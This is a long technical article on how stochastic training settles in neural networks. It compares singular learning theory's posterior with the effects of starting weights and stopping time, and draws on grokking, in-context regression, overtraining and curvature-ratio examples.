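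In the last row, Q has zero slope everywhere on the line, so every batch gradient is zero there and the runs stick. Singular learning theory predicts only a weak preference for the origin in this case, so the posterior concentrates there slowly as data accumulate. By the standard definition, λ is 1/4 both at the origin and on the rest of the line, and only the multiplicity differs, so the preference grows with log n. The preference is much stronger in the third row, where λ is 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line.

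The post acknowledges that it studies only models with one or two weights that are linear in their input, using artificial Gaussian data. According to the post, large language models also seldom train to convergence, and their critical points tend to be saddle points. Corlouer proves that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum of these simple models, but the exact conditions under which this holds in real networks are unknown.

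### How noise moves weights along an exact symmetry

Noise can move the weights along a symmetry even though no batch has a slope in that direction, because a step of finite size leaves the curve of constant loss. Take the earlier model with output abx. For input x = 1 and error g on the batch, a step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

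Gradient flow omits the η² term, so it keeps a² − b² constant. If the answers contain noise, g never settles at zero, and the two weights become equal in size whatever their starting values. Without noise, the run from (1, 0) ended at about (1.27, 0.79); with noise, it would continue towards (1, 1). With η = 0.001 and errors of typical size 1, single-example batches remove about 10% of the imbalance in 100,000 steps, and batches of 100 remove 0.1% over the same number of steps.

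*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of symmetries, gradient noise makes the weights drift systematically towards a unique point. *SGD vs GD* (Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion) shows that in two-layer linear networks, gradient descent preserves the rank of the initial weights, whereas label noise lowers it from any starting point. *A strong implicit bias in SGD dynamics towards much simpler subnetworks* (Ganguli) describes sets of weights that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave once it enters them. Noise can therefore remove some of the influence of the starting point, but it need not take the weights to where the posterior has most of its probability.

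### The case for a tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that late training does resemble sampling from the posterior, with an adjustment for how easily training can reach each region. They compare the movement of the weights to diffusion through porous rock, where narrow passages slow the spread. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time. In their model it grows as

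t^(d/(2λ))

where λ is the local learning coefficient and d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the region that training can reach expands. They derive that d is at most λ late in training, so the distance grows no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

If a local steady state exists, its density is proportional to exp(−γL(w)/D), where γ is a constant and D measures how freely the weights diffuse. This matches a tempered posterior except for the prior. D equals ξ^(2 − 2λ/d), where ξ is the length scale over which movement is averaged. Training may therefore concentrate more heavily than the posterior in some regions because it can't easily reach others.

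The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, weights near a critical point and a nearly constant λ in that region. It also treats D as a single number, the same in every direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify this last assumption for late training, but it implies a variance proportional to 1/h along quadratic directions, and Ignashin's group measured a different relationship along the stiffest ones.

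Their experiments on larger networks measured how far the weights moved.

| Network | Estimated λ | Fitted d | Exponent | Distance after ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |
| VGG16 (images) | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 1.002 times |

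Ordinary diffusion would give a factor of 3.2. The power law fits well, with r² of at least 0.98, but the fit does not test the role of λ. They obtained d by fitting a line to the logarithms of distance and time and multiplying its slope by 2λ, so any other value of λ would have fitted equally well with a different d. The image networks had almost stopped moving, which could mean they had reached a steady state or were stuck.

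They tested the posterior itself only on a toy problem, training many identical small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often stochastic gradient descent and Langevin sampling ended in each. Before the correction, stochastic gradient descent gave one cluster more weight than the posterior did. After the correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

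That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking how well the theoretical distribution matched the solutions from training. The Langevin samples also only approximated the true posterior, and *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that such samplers lack guarantees for degenerate posteriors, though they recover useful local information. Hennick and De Baerdemacker restrict their claim to plain stochastic gradient descent and leave open whether it reaches a steady state and how long that would take.

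### Langevin dynamics where the loss is zero

The theory is more developed for equal noise. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics that starts at zero loss, as the learning rate goes to zero. It sorts the points of zero loss by λ and multiplicity and derives the motion within each class. The weights drift towards more degenerate points, and the drift grows without bound as they get close.

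The loss a²b² shows why. Suppose the weights lie on the line b = 0, at some distance a from the crossing. The weight b fluctuates quickly across the valley, while a changes slowly. Larsson's heuristic calculation averages over the fast fluctuations and leaves a drift of

−1/a

plus random noise in a. Once a run reaches the crossing, it stays there. By the same formula, Langevin dynamics would also reach the origin on the loss w₁⁴(w₁² + w₂²)², where Corlouer's runs stuck. The equal noise of the Langevin process remains at full strength on the line.

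One unit of time in this calculation corresponds to 1/η² training steps if the gradient noise has a variance of 2 in each direction. Half of all runs that start at (0.53, 0), where gradient flow came to rest in the earlier example, reach the crossing within about 0.1 units, or about 100,000 steps at η = 0.001. If the noise's standard deviation is 100 times smaller, this takes about a billion steps. The number of steps needed to relax into the valley grows only as 1/η.

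These results do not yet describe practical training. Larsson identifies a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the full process converges to it. His method requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and does not immediately extend to noise shaped like the Hessian. Li and colleagues, whose earlier work he summarizes, prove convergence under more general noise, but only where the minima form a smooth surface and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) also assumes that the minima form a connected surface, and analyzes the slow drift along it for stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

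*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves that Langevin dynamics first converges quickly to the minima, then diffuses more slowly along them. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared slope to be at least some constant times the excess loss. For a quadratic loss, that constant can't exceed twice the smallest positive curvature. Near-flat directions therefore make the constant small, and the "fast" phase could outlast training.

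### How quickly the curvature vanishes near a singularity

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, relates the approach to a singular point to the Fisher information matrix. Suppose the weights approach the point along a path on which the excess loss falls as r^(2k), where r is the distance left to go. Shirodkar proves that, under suitable conditions, the Fisher curvature along the degenerate direction falls as

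r^(2(k − 1))

and that this direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For a loss of w⁴, k is 2, so moving ten times closer reduces the Fisher curvature a hundredfold. An ordinary quadratic direction has k = 1 and constant curvature. Shirodkar calls a direction dead if its curvature vanishes in this way, and sloppy if its curvature is small but stays above zero.

Shirodkar's formula describes how the Fisher curvature falls with the weight's distance from zero, not with training time. On the loss w^(2k), with k of 2 or more, gradient flow shrinks that distance as t^(−1/(2k − 2)). Substituting this into the formula makes the curvature fall as 1/t for every such k. The relaxation time along the direction is therefore always comparable to the time already spent training, so the weight never finishes settling. Because the 1/t rate doesn't depend on k, one can't find k from the curvature's decay over time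 alone. Shirodkar confirmed the rate with distance numerically on three controlled families of models, but the predictions for training paths do not apply to standard Adam, which treats each weight separately.

### Progress outside the stiffest directions

Measurements on real networks show that training moves the weights outside the stiffest directions. Gur-Ari (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few stiffest directions, about as many as there are categories, which suggested that learning might happen mostly in those directions.

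In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by changing the updates partway through training. They used a fully connected network on 5,000 images of digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences. At every step they recomputed the ten stiffest directions for the image networks and the two stiffest for the transformer. When they kept only the part of each update along these directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part, leaving only a small remainder, the loss fell as fast as before. Training was far from finished at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

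Batch noise explains the apparent contradiction. It repeatedly pushes the weights slightly up the steep walls of a valley, so the gradient points mostly back down. These corrections cancel over time, while the small movements along the valley floor accumulate. When Song and colleagues removed the noise by training on the full dataset, the gradient no longer aligned with the stiffest directions.

Later experiments mostly support this. *BSFA* (2025) reports that training speed depends strongly on how updates are scaled outside the stiffest directions, and hardly at all on how they are scaled along them. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the stiffest directions from the start of training. The networks often matched the accuracy of ordinary training, but training often diverged at larger learning rates. The stiffest directions can still influence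 where the weights go. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that noise along them steers training towards regions of lower curvature, much as fluctuations in w₁ moved Corlouer's runs along the line.

None of this shows that the softest directions settle. Removing ten directions leaves others that range from moderately stiff to exactly flat. In the earlier example of 48 directions, the ten stiffest have curvatures of about 0.07 or more, and about six of the other 38 still settle within an effective training time of 100. Progress along those six or so would be enough to explain the falling loss.

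The choice of optimizer could change this. Song's team measured how far each optimizer moved the transformer's weights per unit of gradient outside the stiffest directions, averaged over the first 1,000 steps. Plain gradient descent gave 0.01, its learning rate. Momentum raised this to 0.083, and Adam with momentum reached 2.7 at a nominal learning rate of 0.001. If that rate applied evenly across these directions, 1,000 steps of Adam would give an effective training time of 2,700, compared with 10 for plain gradient descent. But the measure gives most weight to directions with large gradients, so it may be a poor guide to movement along the softest ones.

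### Learning-rate decay

Many language-model developers hold the learning rate high for most of training and lower it sharply at the end. Following earlier work by Wen and colleagues, *Through the River* (2025) explains this schedule by comparing the loss surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream while bouncing between the valley walls. Lowering the rate lets them sink to the riverbed, which reduces the loss.

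In a quadratic model, the drop in loss when the learning rate is lowered at the end of training is weak evidence about whether near-flat directions have settled. Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps at learning rate η = 0.001 and then lowers η steadily to zero over another 10,000. With gradient noise σ = 1 and one example per batch, noise adds about 0.00025 to the loss along each direction with curvature h = 1, or 0.25 over a thousand such directions. The decay removes nearly all of this excess loss, but along a direction with h = 0.0001, the same 10,000 steps close only about 0.05% of the initial distance to the minimum.

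*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plotted the loss along the line from the weights before the decay to the final weights and found a valley. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found the same pattern in a convolutional network as in a language model. In both, the largest curvature tended to rise as the learning rate fell, and the early decay steps pointed more towards stiff directions. This fits the idea that decay mainly removes bouncing across the valley.

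*AMUSE* (2026) lists several recent optimizers that either speed up movement along the river or damp the bouncing. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), momentum helps on a very flat, slowly turning river mainly by allowing a larger learning rate, not by directly speeding up movement. This need not conflict with the tenfold speed-up mentioned earlier, which comes from summing gradients and disappears if momentum averages them instead.

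The river picture supports only part of the claim that starting weights and stopping time decide where the weights end up along near-flat directions. If the loss is still falling along the river when training ends, the stopping time determines how far the weights have travelled, but they may be a long way from where they started. A river is also only one path through weight space, and its existence is not evidence about the many other flat directions that have no useful slope.

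### Evidence from realistic networks

Nobody has yet shown that stochastic training settles along near-flat directions in a network of realistic size. The match with a tempered posterior comes from a toy dataset, the clearest drift towards degenerate points comes from models with two weights, and the noise measurements in the larger NanoGPT cover only its 20 stiffest directions.

The most direct evidence on starting weights suggests that training does not settle along near-flat directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines the matrix that gives the change in the final weights for a small change in the initial ones. A singular value of 1 means that such a change survives training at its original size, as it does along an exactly flat direction without noise. The paper identifies a large group of directions with singular values close to 1. Training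 confined to these directions needed about 4,000 of them to succeed, whereas a few hundred directions with the smallest singular values were enough. Differences in the starting weights therefore persisted along the directions that training hardly used. The experiment covers one small network and one length of training.

Noise could still erase such differences in longer runs or at higher learning rates. When the learning rate changes during training, the formula for drift along a symmetry uses the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps in place of η² times the number of steps. For the CIFAR-10 network that Kühn and Rosenow trained for 30 epochs, this sum is about 0.11, or about 11 if momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. By the two-weight formula, gradient noise with a variance of 0.01 would remove about 0.1% of the initial imbalance without momentum and 10% with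 it. A variance of 1 would remove 10% without momentum and practically all of it with momentum, so whether noise erases the imbalance in a real network depends on how large the noise is along the relevant weights.

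## What changes when networks are trained longer or altered early

Changing the length of training, or altering the network partway through, tests the two views more directly than measuring a finished network, which rarely shows why its weights ended up where they did. If the stopping time determines the result, training longer on the same data should keep changing it. If training behaves like sampling from the posterior, then once the run has settled, only more data, and not more steps, should change which solution it favors.

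### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 after 96. The network soon gave the right answer for every training example but failed on held-out ones. After much more training on the same data, its accuracy on the held-out examples rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

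Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer. They trained it on a random half of the 9,409 possible sums for 150,000 steps, each on the full training set, using the optimizer AdamW without weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, when the training loss was about 0.002. By the time accuracy on the held-out sums approached 99%, the training loss had fallen to about 0.0002.

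This drop has little effect in the free-energy formula. With about 4,700 training examples, it changes the free energy by 8.5, as much as a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient λ would. But gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss no matter how small the loss is, and the only other influence in this run was dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each step.

Stopping this run at 1,000 steps would have produced a network that had only memorized its training examples. The posterior doesn't change while the dataset is fixed, so even on the Bayesian view the early network had not yet settled. Grokking is therefore clear evidence that the stopping time can determine which solution a network has, but it doesn't explain why the later solution generalizes.

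### Two explanations of the delay

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, argue that the general solution has a lower λ than the memorizing one. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, on addition modulo 53. Over 100 random seeds, λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out sums climbed.

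The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, or total curvature, followed nearly the same curve as the estimated λ until grokking was over. It then rose again while the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau. Total curvature would have tracked the transition about as well as λ until grokking ended.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't support the claimed order. In the formulas, p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden units. For a memorizing network, in which the first layer stays at its random starting values, λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For a general solution that uses all its hidden units independently, λ is ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing network and about 80,900 for the general one.

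The general solution would fall below the top of the memorizing range only if it used fewer than about 340 distinct units. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility and treat their formula as a reference value. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorizing formula leaves out the first layer's weights. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence than the formulas.

None of this determines how long the delay lasts. Cullen and colleagues use λ to rank the solutions and leave the timing to be explained by the dynamics of optimization. They explicitly decline to treat training steps as additional samples.

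Tian and colleagues define a low-loss region as all the weights whose loss on a given set of examples is below some threshold. The training examples define one such region and the held-out examples define another. If the two regions only partly overlap, a run can enter the training region first and reach the overlap later. The weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100% because the loss is still above zero, and these changes can carry them into the overlap. How long that takes depends on the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights. Tian and colleagues call these factors secondary and don't predict the delay.

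Tian and colleagues' main experiment changes only how the sums are divided between the training and held-out sets. A random split often puts a + b in one set and its mirror image, b + a, which has the same answer, in the other. When they kept all mirror images together, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, which used different seeds and splits. They then varied how many mirror images stayed together and, separately, the size of a random training set. Coverage in the table is the share of sums that appear in the training set in at least one order.

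| How the sums were divided | Share used for training | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 75% | yes |
| At random | 45% | 70% | yes |
| At random | 40% | 64% | incomplete |
| 60% of mirror images together | 50% | 68% | yes |
| 70% of mirror images together | 50% | 65% | incomplete |
| All mirror images together | 50% | 50% | no |

The 68% is probably an error, since the definition of coverage gives about 70%. In both series, grokking appears once coverage reaches roughly two thirds. This is good evidence that the amount of distinct information in the training set matters, but weaker evidence that misaligned regions are the root cause. A network that fits the training examples but not the held-out ones lies outside the overlap by definition, so calling the regions misaligned is largely another way of saying that memorizing solutions exist. In the scheme of Tian and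 colleagues, the split that prevents grokking has too little information, and its regions are still misaligned.

A threshold in the amount of training data needed to generalize would fit the degeneracy view. Memorizing more examples constrains more combinations of weights and so raises λ, whereas the λ of a general rule need not grow with the data. But the runs ended after 150,000 steps, so it is unclear whether networks trained on less data than the threshold would never generalize or only need more training.

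### General solutions that give way to specialized ones

Longer training can also take a network the other way. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The eight weights, which together define a task, stay the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to infer them from the examples so far. One network received a new task for every sequence, while each of the others saw tasks from a fixed list of between one and 32,768.

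Two prediction methods do well here. Ridge regression estimates the weights anew from the examples and works for any task. The specialized method compares the examples with every task on the list and averages the tasks according to how well each fits. It is more accurate than ridge regression on listed tasks and less accurate on others.

With up to about four tasks, the networks went straight to the specialized method. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. The turning point came after 2,570 steps for 16 tasks and 14,700 steps for 128. With 362 or more tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and stayed near it until training ended at 150,000 steps.

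Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the tradeoff between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula, which can favor a simple, less accurate solution when there are few examples and a more complex, accurate one as the number of examples grows. A longer list of tasks should raise the λ of the specialized solution and reduce its advantage in loss, which would delay the switch.

Their measurements partly agree. The estimated λ of networks that ended with the specialized method rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about where the temporary ridge phase begins to appear. Above 32 tasks it levelled off, which they had not expected. They suggest that these networks may only approximate the specialized method.

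Taken literally, the formula predicts the switch far too early. For 128 tasks, the two methods differ by at least 1 in mean squared error, according to a rough calculation from their definitions. If their values of λ differed by 100, the posterior would switch away from ridge regression after about 650 sequences, which is less than one training batch. The network began to move away from it after about 15 million sequences. For the posterior to switch that late, the values of λ would have to differ by about 900,000, in a network where λ can't exceed 1.3 million.

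Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to the Bayesian calculation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise don't say which number of examples n corresponds to a given training step. Until that relation is specified, the timing of a switch can't be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Slow relaxation is another possible explanation. Every sequence helps the network learn ridge regression, but with 128 tasks only one sequence in 128 carries information about any particular task. A longer list of tasks should therefore make the slope towards the specialized method weaker and the switch later. Slow relaxation could also explain why some networks never left ridge regression, even though the posterior should always leave it eventually, because their training may have stopped too soon. Carroll and colleagues list undertraining among the possible reasons, along with limited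 capacity and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning.

Grokking is an acknowledged problem for the explanation based on a tradeoff between loss and complexity. If the generalizing solution has lower complexity (λ) and no higher loss, the formula's leading terms never favor the memorizing solution. The memorizing solution must then appear early because of the smaller terms or the dynamics of training.

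### Separating steps from samples

Each step of the regression experiment used 1,024 new sequences, so steps and data grew together, as they do in single-pass language-model pretraining. In a quadratic model, gradient descent with learning rate η converges within T steps along directions with curvature above about 1/(ηT), while n training examples constrain the posterior along directions with curvature above about 1/n. If every step adds B examples, n is BT, and both thresholds fall in proportion to 1/T. We therefore can't tell from a late change in such a run alone whether the extra steps or the extra data caused it.

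Changing the learning rate schedule is one way to separate the effect of effective training time from that of the number of training sequences. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily from zero to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps, and all the networks that later specialized moved away from ridge regression during this period. The network with 128 tasks reached its turning point after about 14,700 steps, at an effective training time of about 6.5. At a constant rate of 0.003, it would reach the same effective time after about 2,200 steps. If the turning point moved to about step 2,200, effective training time would be the better explanation, but if it stayed at about 15 million sequences, the number of sequences would be. Adam complicates the test, and a high learning rate at the start might make training unstable.

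A fuller design would draw all batches from a fixed pool of sequences and vary the pool's size independently of the number of steps. Gradient noise would stay roughly the same if the batch size and learning rate were held constant. For example, 150,000 steps would use each sequence about 154 times in a pool of one million, but once or twice in a pool of 100 million.

| Change to the run | If effective training time decides | If the posterior for the actual pool decides |
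|---|---|---|
| More steps, same pool | moves further towards the specialized method | no change once settled |
| Lower learning rate, same steps and pool | moves less far | no change once settled |
| Larger pool, same steps | little change | specialized method gains probability |

The condition "once settled" needs a separate test, because otherwise any contrary result could be dismissed by saying the network had not settled yet. Some runs could start from a network that uses ridge regression and others from one that uses the specialized method. If they all reach the same solution, the starting weights no longer matter. With small pools, the network could also memorize individual sequences, so the experimenter would have to measure its error on new sequences from the listed tasks.

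Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Grokking experiments vary the number of steps while the data stay fixed, and the result changes. Tian and colleagues came close to the opposite case, varying the data while the number of steps stays fixed, with a different problem, x to the power y modulo 1997. They increased the range of x and y, which raised the number of training examples from about 4,700 to two million, but the number of steps also fell from 150,000 to about 62,000. For each dataset, they trained networks at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

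With more data, fewer runs ended in memorization, and none did with the largest dataset. More runs learned the training and held-out examples at about the same time, but more also failed to learn either. The amount of data affects the solution even without additional steps, so training time alone can't explain the results. The results alone don't favor either view, because more data changes both the posterior and the loss surface that gradient descent follows.

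### Sensitivity after long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found evidence against the simple relaxation formula's assumption that curvature stays fixed. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on instruction-following data. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) scored about 2% lower on standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. Models with seven billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

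The saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and a lower rate. To remove this difference in rate, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions.

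Small noise with equal variance in every direction raises the loss on average by half that variance times the sum of all the curvatures. Total curvature therefore appears to grow as pretraining continues, although Springer and colleagues scaled the noise to each weight's initial spread, which gives some curvatures more weight than others. We can infer little about the softest directions from this growth, because they contribute little to the total. In the earlier example of 48 directions, with curvatures evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to a millionth, the eight stiffest account for about 90% of the total.

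A theoretical model shows how learning itself can create curvature. Suppose a network computes the product ab and the target is s. While a and b are both near zero, a small change in either one barely affects the output. Once the network has learned the target with a = b = √s, the Fisher curvature along each weight is s. A linear network with small initial weights learns its strongest patterns first and then weaker ones, and each new pattern makes the output sensitive to weight changes in more directions. If a network has 100 inputs and outputs, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each weight, learning a pattern with a strength below 0.02 makes the noisy network worse, even though it improves the original.

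This complicates both views. Directions that start out nearly flat can become stiff, the reverse of the earlier example of changing curvature, so training doesn't simply drift towards flatter regions. A rise in sensitivity as the loss falls fits the trade-off between loss and complexity, but Springer and colleagues' models trained in a single pass, so their experiment also can't separate the effect of more steps from that of more samples.

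The learning rate may be part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the greater sensitivity to learning-rate decay. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η, so halving the learning rate allows it to double. They note that nobody has proved this for large language models. In the controlled experiment, every model finished at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain the result, but longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

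Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each at several learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal features had moved further from the original ones. The quadratic formula can't explain this difference, because it gives the same result for a smaller learning rate and a proportionally larger number of steps. The finite-step effect along symmetries described in the previous section might explain it, since that effect depends on the square of the learning rate.

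Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, deliberately changed the curvature by using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from solutions where a small displacement raises the loss sharply. The researchers pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pretrained with AdamW.

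Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less than other models with equal pretraining loss. They matched the losses because SAM might merely have slowed training, which would act like stopping early. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of decay at the end of training had similar benefits, even where they made the original model slightly worse. These results count against treating pretrained weights as a sample from the posterior, because the posterior for a given dataset doesn't depend on the optimizer. They also show that the pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how flat the loss is around the weights.

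### Altering training early or late

The idea that early training has lasting effects is older. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 images and later switched to sharp ones. The networks recovered if the switch came early, but if it came too late, their test accuracy stayed lower however long they trained afterwards. Turning the images upside down for the same period did no lasting damage, so the effect depended on the detail missing from the blurred images.

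Golatkar, Achille and Soatto followed this up in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) by switching weight decay on or off partway through training. Networks that had weight decay only in the early phase generalized about as well as those that had it throughout, while adding it only after that phase brought little benefit. In a quadratic model, the effect of early weight decay fades as training continues, and fades fastest along directions of high curvature. A lasting effect on test accuracy therefore suggests either that early weight decay changed the weights along directions with too little curvature for later training to undo the change, or that it led the network to a different part of the loss surface.

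*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) investigates when a run settles into one such part. The experimenters trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the data in different orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. On CIFAR-10, the error rose sharply in the middle of the line if they copied the network at the start of training, but stayed low if they copied it after about the first 3%. For ResNet-50, a larger image network trained on ImageNet, this change came after about 20%.

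From that point on, the order of the data no longer determines which region the copies reach, at least if two networks share a region only when the loss stays low along the straight line between them. If curved paths also count, almost any two networks may belong to the same region. Tian and colleagues found such paths between pairs of transformers trained separately on the modular sums. Along each path the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave similar results. They conjecture that the whole low-loss region is connected.

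If that is right, no barrier in the loss permanently separates the solutions that different runs reach. A run could still stay in the region it entered early, because gradient descent may move too slowly along the connecting path, or not at all. This favors the view that a run's history matters, but it doesn't single out the initial weights, because the order of the data in the early steps also matters.

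Later training can still change some properties of a network that settled into one region early. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, just over 1% as many. Compared with ordinary training, using SAM for these last 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and by 40% after rounding the weights to four bits each.

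## When weakly trained directions change answers on new inputs

The dispute is over whether the starting weights, the stopping time or the degeneracy of the loss determined the network's final position. It matters for behavior only where near-flat directions affect the network's answers on inputs from outside the training distribution.

### The ratio of two curvatures

If two networks' weights differ by a small distance s along one direction, their disagreement, measured as half the average squared difference between their outputs, is about ½hs² on the training inputs and ½h_new s² on the new ones. Here h and h_new are the curvatures of this measure on the two sets of inputs. For squared error and a perfect fit, h is also the curvature of the training loss. The ratio h_new/h is the disagreement on new inputs per unit of disagreement on the training inputs. A low h alone doesn't make this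 ratio high. For example, h and h_new are both zero along a symmetry that leaves the network's function unchanged.

The direction with the largest ratio often mixes several weights. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9999 in the training data. The direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount has a curvature of 0.0001, because the changes nearly cancel on every training input. If the features are uncorrelated on new inputs, the curvature along the same direction is 1 and the ratio is 10,000.

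To find such directions in general, let A be the matrix of curvatures on the training inputs and B the matrix on the new inputs. The directions v that solve

Bv = ρAv

include the one with the largest ratio, and ρ is the ratio along v. A and B are too big to store for a large network, but one can still find the top direction by repeated multiplication:

1. Start with a random direction v and compute Bv, which takes about as much computation as a gradient or two.
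2. Solve (A + μI)u = Bv for u, where I is the identity matrix. The small constant μ prevents exactly flat directions from giving infinite ratios. A natural choice is about 1/t, where t is the effective training time, since training has barely moved the weights along directions flatter than that.
3. Scale u to length one, use it as the new v, and repeat until it stops changing.

The second step takes the most computation. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, solve equations of the same form for an image network with 22 million weights, so the calculation is feasible at that size.

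### A model with two features

The effect of the ratio is easiest to see when each direction is a single weight, as in the earlier sensor example. Suppose a linear model has two uncorrelated, mean-zero features, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. The features have variances of 1 and 0.0001 in the training data, and both variances are 1 on new inputs. The true weights are (1, 1), and the answers contain no noise. The ratio of the curvature on new inputs to the curvature on the training data is then 1 for w₁ and 10,000 for w₂.

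The loss is half the mean squared error. After an effective training time of 100, w₁ has reached its true value from any reasonable starting value. The table shows w₂ for two starting values.

| Effective training time | Initial w₂ | Final w₂ | Excess training loss | Excess loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.99 | 0.00005 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −2 | −1.97 | 0.0004 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1.00005 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁹ |
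| 100,000 | −2 | 0.9999 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

At the earlier time, both models fit the training data almost perfectly. But for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, one gives 1.99 and the other −1.97, when the right answer is 1. After a thousand times as much training, their outputs no longer differ.

A Bayesian learner would also be uncertain about w₂. With a standard normal prior and noise of variance 1 in the answers, the posterior variance of w₂ is 0.5 after 10,000 examples and 0.01 after a million, however long training lasts. The learning coefficient doesn't help predict w₂ here, because the model has a single minimum.

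More varied data would reduce the disagreement under both accounts. If x₂ had a variance of 1 in 1% of the training examples, its overall variance would rise to about 0.01. Training for an effective time of 100 would then close 64% of the gap. Closing that much of the gap with the original data would take about a hundred times as long.

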